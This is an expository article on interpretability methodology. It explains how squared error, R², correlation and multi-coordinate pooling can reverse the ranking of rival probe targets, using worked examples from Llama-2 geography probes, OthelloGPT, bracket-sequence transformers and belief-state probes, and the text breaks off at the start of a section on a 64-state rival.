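# How the choice of probe metric decides which interpretation of a neural network wins

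## Probes, targets and the three comparisons a score is asked to settle

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers, called activations. Training determines what these numbers stand for, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. Probing is one of the most common methods they use. A researcher collects the activations for many inputs, chooses a quantity that the network might represent (the target), and trains a small separate model (the probe) to predict the target from the activations. Good predictions count as evidence that the activations encode the target.

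A probe's score depends on the metric, and the choice of metric matters most when comparing two interpretations of a network, because each interpretation usually has its own target. A metric that is fair for comparing probes on one target can favour one of two targets for reasons unrelated to the network.

### One linear probe, from data to score

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models made by Meta. Their target was each place's latitude and longitude. They gathered 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places, leaving out those whose Wikipedia articles drew few readers. They ran each name through the network and saved the activations at its last token (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit). Each layer of Llama-2-7B, the 7-billion-parameter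 model, yields 4,096 numbers per name. For one layer, these form a table $A$ with a row for each place and a column for each number. A second table $Y$ holds the true coordinates. They don't change the network after this.

The probe is linear, so each predicted coordinate is a weighted sum of the 4,096 activations. Ridge regression picks the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

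The first term is the total squared miss. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

A probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate can memorise much of the data it was fitted to, so its score on those places is of little use. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe on some of the places, tuned $\lambda$ within that group, and computed the score on the rest, the held-out data. A subtler leak occurs when someone tries every layer and reports the best held-out score, because they have used the held-out data to choose the layer. Barenholtz (2026) avoided this when he reran the experiment in *World Properties without World Models*. He set aside a fifth of the training places, chose the layer on those, refitted the probe and scored it once on the test places.

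Gurnee and Tegmark report an R² of 0.881 for Llama-2-7B, and Barenholtz's run agrees, with 0.88 on each coordinate. R² compares a probe with the null predictor, which ignores the activations and always outputs the target's mean, here the average latitude and longitude. The null predictor scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, so a probe at 0.88 has an average squared error 12% as large as the null predictor's.

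### What a score gets compared with

A probe score of 0.88 settles very little on its own. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset. Their proposed definition also includes a loss function and a tolerance. A feature is linearly represented if some linear probe gets the average loss below the tolerance. Under this definition, the metric is part of the claim, so two people who use different losses are testing different claims.

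The three comparisons that researchers make with probe scores all appear in one set of results on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so they concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later tried a different target: whether the disc on a square belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine"), to the opponent ("yours") or to nobody.

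| Target | Probe | Accuracy after one layer | Accuracy after six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | Linear | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Black / white / empty | Nonlinear | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Mine / yours / empty | Linear | 94.8% | 99.6% |

Reading along a row compares layers with the target and the test games fixed, which is the safest use of a score. Gurnee and Tegmark compared layers this way and found that the accuracy of their map climbs through the first half of the network and then levels off. They also compared models, and found that R² on the world's places rises from 0.881 to 0.896 to 0.911 as Llama-2 grows from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Comparing models needs some care, because larger models have more activations per layer and so give the probe more weights to fit. When Barenholtz compared language models with much shorter word vectors, he also reduced every representation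 to 300 dimensions, which lowered Llama-2-7B's R² on places by only 0.01 to 0.02.

The top and bottom rows compare rival targets on the same activations, which is how probe scores are used to choose between rival interpretations. After six layers, "mine or yours" scores almost 25 points higher than "black or white". This comparison is unusually fair because, at any given move, one target is just a relabelling of the other, so someone who knew only the square and the move number could guess equally well on both. (Nanda and colleagues put the accuracy of such guessing at 61.8% for black and white.) Most rival targets are less evenly matched, because they differ in units, in spread or in how many numbers they contain.

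Only the probe changes between the top two rows. A linear probe adds up activations with fixed weights. To turn "mine or yours" into "black or white", it would have to reverse its answer on every other move, and no weighted sum can do that. A nonlinear probe can learn the reversal, so its 98.7% partly reflects the probe's own computation. The nonlinear probe also nearly erases the gap between the two interpretations. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how powerful a probe should be, and reports linear and nonlinear probes side by side. The choice hardly matters for places, where a nonlinear probe raised Gurnee and Tegmark's R² for Llama-2-7B from 0.881 to 0.897. On a dataset of news headlines, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one.

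Changing the data while keeping the target can matter far more. In a random split, the held-out places have neighbours in the training set. Gurnee and Tegmark also held out one country at a time and measured proximity error, the share of other places predicted to lie closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does. For Llama-2-7B it rose from 0.071 to 0.170. Random performance is 0.5, so they judged that generalisation suffered but stayed clearly better than random. Barenholtz held out one continent at a time and used R², which fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, both worse than the null predictor. Holding out a continent leaves a bigger gap in the training data than holding out a country, so the metric can't fully explain the different verdicts, but it probably explains part of the difference. Gurnee and Tegmark observed that their probes put held-out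 countries in the right position relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position, and R² penalises that kind of error more than a measure of relative nearness does.

### When the metrics must agree

R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the target's variance on the test data. When two probes are compared on the same target and test set, that variance is constant, so the probe with the lower squared error always has the higher R².

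Change the target or the data and the divisor changes, and the guarantee is gone. (For a target with two coordinates it holds for each coordinate separately.)

R² and squared error can rank two probes in opposite orders when only the data differ. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed for the coordinates of places within New York City, where Llama-2-7B's R² was only 0.219, against 0.881 for the world. Squared error in degrees would put the city far ahead, because New York spans roughly half a degree in each direction and even the null predictor has small errors there. Barenholtz's world probe for the same model had median errors of 3 degrees of latitude and 8 of longitude.

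A new target can do the same, with more direct consequences for interpretation. In *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry*, Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates depth from a photograph of an object under striped light, to find out whether it decodes the stripes or recognises outlines and fills in familiar shapes. Averaged over nine layers, their probes predicted edge maps with a mean squared error of 0.000379 and depth maps with 0.001069, and they concluded that edges are 2.82 times more decodable than depth. But their probing analysis doesn't give the variance of either target. If the variance of depth is 2.82 times that of the edge maps, the probes do equally well on both relative to the null predictor. If it is higher than that, depth is more decodable. The errors for depth alone can still be compared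 across layers, and they fall from 0.002284 in the first layer to 0.000371 late in the network. The shortcut diagnosis may well be right anyway, since the network also failed on a flat, featureless plane, where there are stripes but no shape to fill in.

Correlation can disagree with both metrics even on a single target. It measures whether predictions rise and fall with the target, so a probe that put every town 30 degrees too far north would have a perfect correlation despite a large squared error. Gurnee and Tegmark found a smaller disagreement when they reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. As they added components back, the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions, rose much faster than R². They took this to mean that the network represents space explicitly, and that the probe needs the extra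 parameters to convert the network's coordinates into degrees.

The other metrics in use depart further from squared error:

- Accuracy counts correct labels, and selectivity subtracts the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches on a control task with random labels.
- Exact-recovery scores give credit only for a completely correct answer, such as a whole syntax tree or every digit of a number, where a correlation also rewards near misses.
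- Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, with the cost of learning the probe included.
- Usable information is the amount by which the activations reduce the prediction loss of a stated family of probes.
- Floors and ceilings place a score between the best result possible from some simple part of the input and the best possible from all of it.
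- Reverse R² swaps the roles and measures how much of the variance in the activations the target can predict. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes speech models in which a probe could decode phonetic features that accounted for a negligible share of that variance.

### What a good score leaves open

A probe shows that a target is decodable from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. To find out whether the network uses the target, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations and observing the output.

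Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, took a vision model that counts objects and copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, linear probes could read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet copying the activations at those patches did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on the same patches, but copying the activations flipped the answer. The experiment used only one model and 20 pairs of images, but anyone who had ranked its layers by probe accuracy would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place. The Othello result has causal support, because adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves to suit the altered board.

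Choosing the probe that decodes best doesn't reliably give one that passes such a test, either. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary regression probes, which put no penalty on the weights, decoded their targets but failed under intervention. Ridge probes were largely faithful when the researchers chose the strength of the penalty based on intervention results.

Low scores need similar caution. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low accuracy cannot support. For example, a linear probe for black and white discs scored 74.8%, so the network seemed to lack a linear representation of the board, but it had one when the discs were described differently.

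A good score also doesn't rule out that another target fits just as well. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. Suppose the network has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe could then give each feature a weight equal to its country's latitude and place every town at the centre of its country, so the geography would be in the probe. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given only a place's true country and outputs the mean coordinates of that country. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.88 from Llama-2-7B. When he removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict, the R² of a new probe fell to about 0.01.

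Judged by R², then, the map showed only which country each place was in. Yet the same new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Both results are correct, because differences between countries make up about 96% of the variance in the coordinates, and ordering places fairly well from north to south within France or Brazil barely changes R². The 0.01 can therefore be cited as evidence that the network knows only countries, or the 0.55 as evidence that it has a finer map.

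Arithmetic has even more rival targets. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested language models for many candidate concepts in addition and multiplication, and probes could decode the concept in 1,445 of the 1,620 cases (89%). For most pairs of concepts, the probes relied on parts of the activations that overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because related concepts are functions of the same digits.

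## How target variance and dimension enter squared error, R² and correlation

Five formulas cover most probe results for numerical targets, and some short algebra shows when they rank rival targets differently.

### Five scores for the same predictions

A probe makes predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for $n$ test inputs whose true target values are $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The predictions have mean $m_{\text{pred}}$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{pred}}$, and the true values have mean $m_{\text{target}}$ and standard deviation $s_{\text{target}}$.

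- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$.
- RMSE is the square root of MSE. It is in the target's own units, such as degrees of latitude.
- R², as before, is $1 - \text{MSE}/s_{\text{target}}^2$.
- Pearson's correlation $r$ is the average of $(p_i - m_{\text{pred}})(y_i - m_{\text{target}})$, divided by $s_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{target}}$. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's $r$ computed on the ranks of the predictions and targets instead of their values.

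People often square Pearson's $r$ and read the result as a share of variance. A correlation of 0.5 means that a straight-line fit can predict 25% of the variance, and it takes a correlation of 0.71 to reach half, as *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (2024) points out. But $r^2$ is not the same as R². In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. R² is −3, but the correlation is −1, so $r^2$ is a perfect 1.

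Spearman's correlation discards the sizes of the gaps between values. In an example from the physics research centre ICTP, the numbers 2, 9, 189, 3, 21 and 7 get the ranks 6, 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Because 189 is just one place above 21, one huge value can't dominate the score. But a probe that outputs the logarithm of its target gets a perfect Spearman correlation even though nearly all its predictions are wrong.

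### Where squared error comes from

Consider the errors $p_i - y_i$. The average of their squares equals the square of their average plus their variance. Their average is $m_{\text{pred}} - m_{\text{target}}$, and their variance is $s_{\text{pred}}^2 + s_{\text{target}}^2 - 2r\,s_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{target}}$. Adding and subtracting $r^2 s_{\text{target}}^2$ completes a square, which gives

$$\text{MSE} = (m_{\text{pred}} - m_{\text{target}})^2 + (s_{\text{pred}} - r\,s_{\text{target}})^2 + (1 - r^2)\,s_{\text{target}}^2 .$$

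We call these the offset, spread and scatter terms. Offset is error from predictions that are too high or too low on average. Spread is error from predictions that vary too much or too little. Scatter is the error that remains after replacing every prediction $p$ with $a + bp$, using the $a$ and $b$ that minimize squared error.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, derived this split to diagnose business forecasts. They wrote the spread term in an equivalent form, using the slope of a regression of outcomes on forecasts. One set of forecasts of consumer spending for 1953–63 had an $r^2$ of 0.995 with actual spending, but 76% of its squared error was offset because the forecasts were $8.8 billion too low on average.

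Dividing the equation by the target's variance shows how R² relates to correlation:

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{s_{\text{pred}}}{s_{\text{target}}} - r\right)^2 - \left(\frac{m_{\text{pred}} - m_{\text{target}}}{s_{\text{target}}}\right)^2 .$$

R² can never exceed $r^2$, and the gap between them is the error in the predictions' offset and spread. *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (Naveh, Miller and Keinan, 2026) treats $r^2$ as the R² that predictions would have after the best linear recalibration. The two are equal on the data used to fit an ordinary least-squares probe, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves, because fitting removes both kinds of error. On held-out data, R² can be lower than $r^2$.

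| Metric | Offset | Spread | Scatter | Changes with the target's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE and RMSE | Counts | Counts | Counts | Yes |
| R² | Counts | Counts | Counts | No |
| Pearson's r | Ignored | Ignored | Counts | No |
| Spearman's correlation | Ignored | Ignored | Only through the ordering | No |

The gap between squared correlation and R² can be very large. Suppose a probe has a correlation of 0.95 and the ideal spread, but its predictions are too high by 1.5 standard deviations of the target. Its R² is $0.9025 - 0 - 2.25$, or about −1.35. A second probe with a correlation of 0.5, the ideal spread and no offset has an R² of 0.25. On the same target and test data, the first probe is much better by correlation but much worse by R².

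The ideal spread is $r\,s_{\text{target}}$, which is smaller than the target's own spread unless the correlation is perfect. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, predictions that vary as much as the target have an R² of 0, and halving their spread raises it to 0.25. When a probe is uncertain, predictions close to the mean minimise its squared error. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, describe the same effect in solar power, where the forecasts with the lowest squared error lack extremely high and low values.

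*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives another exact way to split squared error, as $(m_{\text{pred}} - m_{\text{target}})^2 + (s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{target}})^2 + 2\,s_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{target}}(1 - r)$. The paper uses this split to explain a pattern found on eight standard regression datasets. During training, squared error often keeps falling long after correlation has stopped improving, because the model is still adjusting the mean and spread of its predictions. A falling loss therefore doesn't have to mean that a probe trained by gradient descent is finding more of the target in the activations.

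### How two targets trade places

Suppose that two interpretations of a network supply two targets, and that a probe for each gives these results:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target, which is also the null predictor's MSE | 0.04 | 1 |
| Probe's MSE | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Probe's R² | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The probe for A has one-fifth the squared error of the probe for B, but the probe for B has a much higher R². Even the null predictor for A, with an MSE of 0.04, has a lower squared error than a very good probe for B.

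The rankings reverse whenever the ratio of the variances is larger than the ratio of the errors. Here B has 25 times the variance of A and only 5 times the error. The ranking by squared error also depends on the units. If someone measures A in units a tenth as large, its variance becomes 4 and its MSE becomes 2. B then has the lower squared error as well, though the network and the probes are unchanged and A's R² stays at 0.5.

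Forecasters usually deal with this problem by reporting a skill score, which Mayer and Yang define as the share of a reference forecast's error that a new forecast removes. R² is the skill score for squared error when the reference is the null predictor.

Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024) used R² to choose between rival targets in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* They trained networks to tell whether a graph contained both a grid and a small house shape or only one of the two. Counting squares (loops of four nodes) solves the task, because a graph has five when both shapes are present and at most four otherwise. They probed one layer of a network with perfect test accuracy and got an R² of 0.93 for the number of squares, 0.89 for the number of triangles, 0.72 for density and 0.30 for average path length. Squared error could not have ranked these targets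 sensibly, because density is a fraction between 0 and 1 and its errors would look tiny next to errors in a count.

However, their appendix describes R² as running from 0 to 1, and some of their plots show every negative value as −0.05, which hides the difference between a probe slightly worse than the null predictor and one with a large offset.

### Narrow ranges and long tails

R² removes the target's units, but it still depends on the test inputs, as with the places in New York City. Suppose a probe's errors are independent of the target and have a variance of 0.1. On inputs where the target has a variance of 1, R² is 0.9 and the correlation is 0.95. On inputs from a narrower range, where the target's variance is 0.2, the probe's MSE is still 0.1, but R² falls to 0.5 and the correlation to 0.82.

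A low R² can therefore mean that there was little variation to predict. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also probed networks trained to recognise toxic drug molecules, where probes for the number of squares had an R² of 0.00 in every layer. A square is a ring of exactly four atoms, which is rare in drugs, so the target probably hardly varied. If the target is constant, computing R² requires dividing by zero. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1.0 for perfect predictions and 0.0 for anything else. Its documentation gives an example in which an error of 0.00000001 in one of three predictions changes the score from 1.0 to 0.0.

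Targets with a long tail, such as word frequencies or city populations, cause a different problem. Most of their variance comes from a few very large values, so those values largely determine R². Taking logarithms first changes which errors matter. Suppose the true values are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and compare two probes:

| Predictions | R² on the raw values | R² on the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
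| 1, 10, 100, 500 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 30, 30, 30, 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The second probe doesn't distinguish the three smaller values, but this barely worsens its score on the raw scale. The raw and logarithmic scales carry the same information about the inputs, since each can be converted into the other. A claim that a network represents population "better" than area may therefore depend on whether the researcher took logarithms of one, both or neither.

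Converting predictions back from logarithms adds another error. If a probe's input leaves 10 and 1,000 equally likely, predicting 100 minimises squared error on the log scale, but the average of the two values is 505, so the converted predictions tend to be too low. Naveh and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a neural network to estimate a gene's activity in one cell type from a measurement of mixed tissue. When they converted its log-scale predictions back, R² was −0.012 while $r^2$ was 0.232. In a further test, they recalibrated the predictions using separate donors, and R² rose from 0.006 to 0.139, which suggests that much of the apparent failure came from errors in offset and spread.

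### Targets with many coordinates

In many interpretations, the target is a list of numbers, such as a position in space or a probability for each of several states. The score then has to combine the coordinates, and squared error and R² can each do this in two ways.

Squared error can be summed or averaged over a target's $K$ coordinates, and the sum is $K$ times the average. The choice does not affect the comparison of two probes on the same target, but it can change the result when rival targets have different numbers of coordinates.

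R² can be pooled across coordinates or averaged over them. Pooled R² is one minus the total squared error divided by the total variance. Averaged R² is the unweighted mean of the R² scores for each coordinate. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) gives formulas for both and shows that pooled R² is also an average of the separate scores, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total variance.

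Suppose one layer's activations give an R² of 0.95 for a target coordinate with a variance of 9, and an R² of 0.10 for a coordinate with a variance of 1. The pooled R² is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.865$, and the averaged R² is 0.525. Another layer gives an R² of 0.85 for the first coordinate and 0.60 for the second, so its pooled R² is 0.825 and its averaged R² is 0.725. The first layer therefore ranks higher on pooled R², and the second ranks higher on averaged R². Because the target and test data are the same for both layers, pooled R² must rank them in the same order as summed squared error, but averaged R² need not.

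*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) argues that pooling is better because only the pooled score keeps the usual meaning of R² as the share of variance explained. Pooling also helps when the coordinates share a unit and the choice of axes is arbitrary, because rotating the axes can change an averaged score but leaves the total error and total variance, and therefore the pooled score, unchanged. But if one coordinate is in metres and another in kilograms, the pooled score depends on the units, and averaging is safer. scikit-learn averages by default but can also pool.

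A pooled score can also hide nearly everything outside the few directions with the most variance. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) looked at this in brain recordings, using a common method that compares two sets of responses by the distances between them. The method weights directions by their variance, and it was practically insensitive to structure beyond roughly the ten largest. If an interpretation predicts a fine detail that carries 2% of the target's variance, the complete absence of that detail lowers pooled R² by only 0.02.

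With one-hot targets, the number of coordinates alone can determine the result of a comparison. A one-hot target represents one of $K$ states as a list of $K$ coordinates, with 1 for the actual state and 0 for the rest. If the states are equally likely, each coordinate equals 1 with probability $1/K$, so its variance is $\frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$. The total variance across the $K$ coordinates is therefore $1 - 1/K$.

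| | 3 states | 64 states |
|---|---|---|
| Null predictor's squared error, summed | 0.667 | 0.984 |
| Null predictor's squared error, averaged | 0.222 | 0.015 |
| Squared error of a probe with R² of 0.9, summed | 0.067 | 0.098 |
| Squared error of a probe with R² of 0.9, averaged | 0.022 | 0.0015 |

If two probes are equally good relative to the null predictor, summed error makes the 3-state interpretation look better by a factor of about 1.5, while averaged error makes the 64-state one look better by a factor of about 14. The null predictor for 64 states even has a lower averaged error (0.015) than the very good probe for 3 states (0.022). Targets that are probabilities, such as belief states, vary less than the one-hot states they describe, so their raw errors can be smaller still.

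*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports squared errors on one-hot targets for a network that works with Sudoku grids. Probes for the content of each cell settle at an MSE of about 0.03 in the middle layers, while probes for the state of rows, columns and boxes come close to zero. For nine equally likely digits, an MSE of 0.03 corresponds to an R² of about 0.70 if the squared errors are averaged over the digits, and about 0.97 if they are summed. The paper also reports AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which doesn't improve simply because a target has low variance. AUC also favors the rows, columns and boxes, where it is near 1.0, over the cells, where it is slightly lower.

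### Many activations and few examples

The number of activations can distort a score just as much as the number of target coordinates. Suppose the target is noise unrelated to the network, and someone fits a least-squares probe with $p$ activations to $n$ examples. Subtracting the mean leaves the list of target values free to vary in $n - 1$ independent directions, and the probe can match it exactly in $p$ of them. On average, the probe captures a share $p/(n-1)$ of the variance, which is its expected R² on the data used for fitting.

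With the 4,096 activations of a Llama-2-7B layer and 5,000 examples, the expected R² for noise is 0.82. Reducing the activations to 300 dimensions lowers it to 0.06. Once $p$ reaches $n - 1$, the probe can usually fit any target perfectly. Comparing training scores therefore tends to favour the wider layer or the larger model, even if neither contains anything relevant.

Correlation is also misleading on the training data, where R² equals $r^2$, so the noise probe with an R² of 0.82 has a correlation of about 0.9. Both metrics fall on held-out data, but R² falls much further. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, the noise probe's held-out correlation will be near 0, but its R² will be around −4.5 because its large, meaningless weights produce predictions that vary wildly. A penalty on the weights, as in ridge regression, shrinks these predictions toward the mean and brings R² back up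 toward 0.

### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

Researchers disagree about whether offset and spread errors should count. Naveh and colleagues chose R² because it penalises these errors, while *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses correlation because it ignores them. The paper also reports all three metrics side by side, so readers can check how the choice affected its results.

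They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to know which type is open. One target was depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. In ([{}]), the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The other target was the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting.

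The depth probe was a ridge regression on the 64 activations of the last layer. The distance probe multiplied the activations at two positions by a learned matrix and used the distance between the resulting points as its prediction. Sharma and colleagues tested the probes on three kinds of data. The first matched the training data. The "longer" test used sequences of at least 128 brackets, after training on sequences of at most 64. The "deeper" test used sequences that reached a depth of at least 8, after training on sequences that never went beyond depth 4.

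| Target | Test data | r | r² | R² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Same distribution | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Depth | Longer | 0.18 | 0.03 | −2.20 | 22.78 |
| Depth | Deeper | 0.38 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 16.14 |
| Distance | Same distribution | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 1.53 |
| Distance | Longer | 0.18 | 0.03 | −1.98 | 41.47 |
| Distance | Deeper | 0.19 | 0.04 | −1.18 | 18.76 |

They argue for correlation because the scale of the target changes between the tests. Mean depth rises from about 1 on ordinary sequences to about 5 on deeper ones, which they say distorts both MSE and R², so that neither reflects whether the probe has recovered the underlying variable. They conclude from the positive correlations that the probes preserve the ordering of depth and distance on the new data but predict the actual values poorly.

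The argument is strong against MSE. The reported numbers imply that the variance of depth rises from about 1.1 to about 8.1 on the deeper sequences, so the null predictor's error also grows more than sevenfold. The argument is weaker against R², which already divides the error by the new variance. R² falls because of offset and spread, which account for less than 2% of the depth probe's squared error on data like the training data, 57% on deeper sequences and 70% on longer ones.

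The depth probe makes real errors on deeper sequences, where the fixed formula it learned for turning activations into a depth gives the wrong answer. This counts against the claim that a particular direction in the activations encodes depth, because any later computation that read depth with the same fixed weights would get it wrong too. But the probe may be at fault rather than the network. In shallow sequences, several directions could track depth equally well, and the probe may have learned one that stops doing so in deeper sequences. The network got at least 99.4% of long-distance brackets right in every test, and interventions suggest that it barely depends on the directions the probes found.

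Mayer and Yang's work on forecasts suggests that ignoring calibration can be reasonable when a model was tuned for a different goal from the one being scored. They compared solar forecasts tuned for low squared error with others tuned for low absolute error. The actual skill scores were 36.1% and 33.7%, but the scores based on correlation were 36.4% and 36.1%. The second set had a lower actual score because it was tuned for absolute error, and correlation corrected for that. But Mayer and Yang also warn that the correlation-based score measures potential rather than actual skill, and that it makes badly biased forecasts look skilful. Sharma and colleagues, however, trained the bracket probes to predict the values themselves, so an offset is a failure at the task the probes were given.

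However, the baseline in R² is too strict here. It always predicts the mean of the test data, which a probe trained on shallow sequences could not have learned. If the mean depth in training was about 1, a predictor that always predicted 1 would have an R² of about −2 on the deeper sequences. The probe's R² of −1.00 is clearly better, so it did pick up some of the shift. Reporting the training-mean baseline as well would have addressed the concern about scale without discarding offset errors altogether.

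None of this explains the result for distance on data like the training data, where the scale hasn't changed. The correlation there is 0.35 and R² is −0.17, so the null predictor has lower squared error than the probe. About a quarter of the probe's error comes from offset and spread. This may be partly because the probe outputs a distance between two points and has no constant that could correct an average error. Sharma and colleagues still list distance among the strongly decodable signals. When they tested harder versions of the task on matching data, they reported R² for depth on the grounds that the concern about scale didn't apply. By the same reasoning, R² is the right metric for distance here.

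The positive correlations are also weaker evidence of a preserved ordering than they may seem. Pearson's $r$ doesn't measure ordering directly, as Spearman's correlation would. Even with the best possible recalibration, the depth probe would reach an R² of only 0.14 on deeper sequences and 0.03 on longer ones. Sharma and colleagues tried stronger penalties and fewer dimensions, but no version of the depth probe had a positive R² on either set. No metric makes the depth probe look good on the new data, though the choice of metric affects whether it looks weak or broken.

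## What sequence models store, and how the fit to belief states is scored

For most networks, researchers have to guess what target to probe for. If they build the source of the training data themselves, they can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would know after each token. Since 2024, researchers have trained small networks on such sources and probed them for this knowledge. Rival interpretations of these networks have targets with 2 to 243 coordinates, so the choice of metric can matter a great deal.

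### What an observer can know about a hidden source

A hidden Markov model is a random source that is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step it moves to a state, possibly the one it was already in, and emits a token. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Many of the experiments use a source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. In its usual settings, Mess3 stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching the state it has reached (a for state 1, b for state 2, c for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

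The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Suppose the tokens are a and then b. Before any token, each state has probability 1/3. After the a, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). To update on the b, the observer first allows for the source's next move, which changes the belief to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). The observer then multiplies each number by the chance that its state emits b, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, let $T^{(x)}$ be the table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits the token $x$. A belief $\eta$, written as a row of numbers, then becomes

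$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is just the sum of the entries above it.

| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| a, a | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| a, b | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| b, a | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about a different state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

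The belief state contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the future. If two sequences lead to the same belief state, any given continuation has the same probability after either one. An ideal predictor can therefore discard the tokens and keep only the belief state.

### The first fits to belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 64 activations per layer to predict the next token of Mess3, giving it only tokens. Using all possible inputs, they fitted a linear probe from the last layer's activations to the three probabilities in the belief state. The probe's predictions formed the fractal when plotted.

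A probe with 64 inputs and only three outputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so they ran several controls. They fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error barely changed. They repeated the analysis at several points in training and found that the fractal emerged gradually. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The centre is the mean belief, so the probe had become the null predictor.

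Shai and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0004 rather than an R². We calculate that the null predictor's squared error after one token, summed over the three probabilities, is 0.40. The R² is therefore above 0.99, whether the 0.0004 is a sum or an average over the three.

This result doesn't show that the network stores beliefs rather than next-token predictions. In Mess3, each is a linear function of the other, so a linear probe that can decode one can decode both. To separate them, the researchers used a process called Random-Random-XOR, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next expects 0 and 1 with equal probability. The probabilities are the same before the second random bit, but the observer's belief is different, because the third bit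 will depend on the bit already seen. The process has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token.

The researchers measured the distance between every pair of belief states as the network represented them. These distances matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The first result adds little to the probe's success, since the researchers had found the representation by fitting it to the beliefs. The second is more informative, because it shows that next-token predictions alone can't account for the distinctions the probe recovered. No single layer held the full set of beliefs, but all the layers together did, which makes sense because the last layer only needs to hold enough to predict the next token.

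The network also did not have to store beliefs in a form that a linear probe could read. Rick Goldstein hand-built a transformer that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### A rival with 64 states

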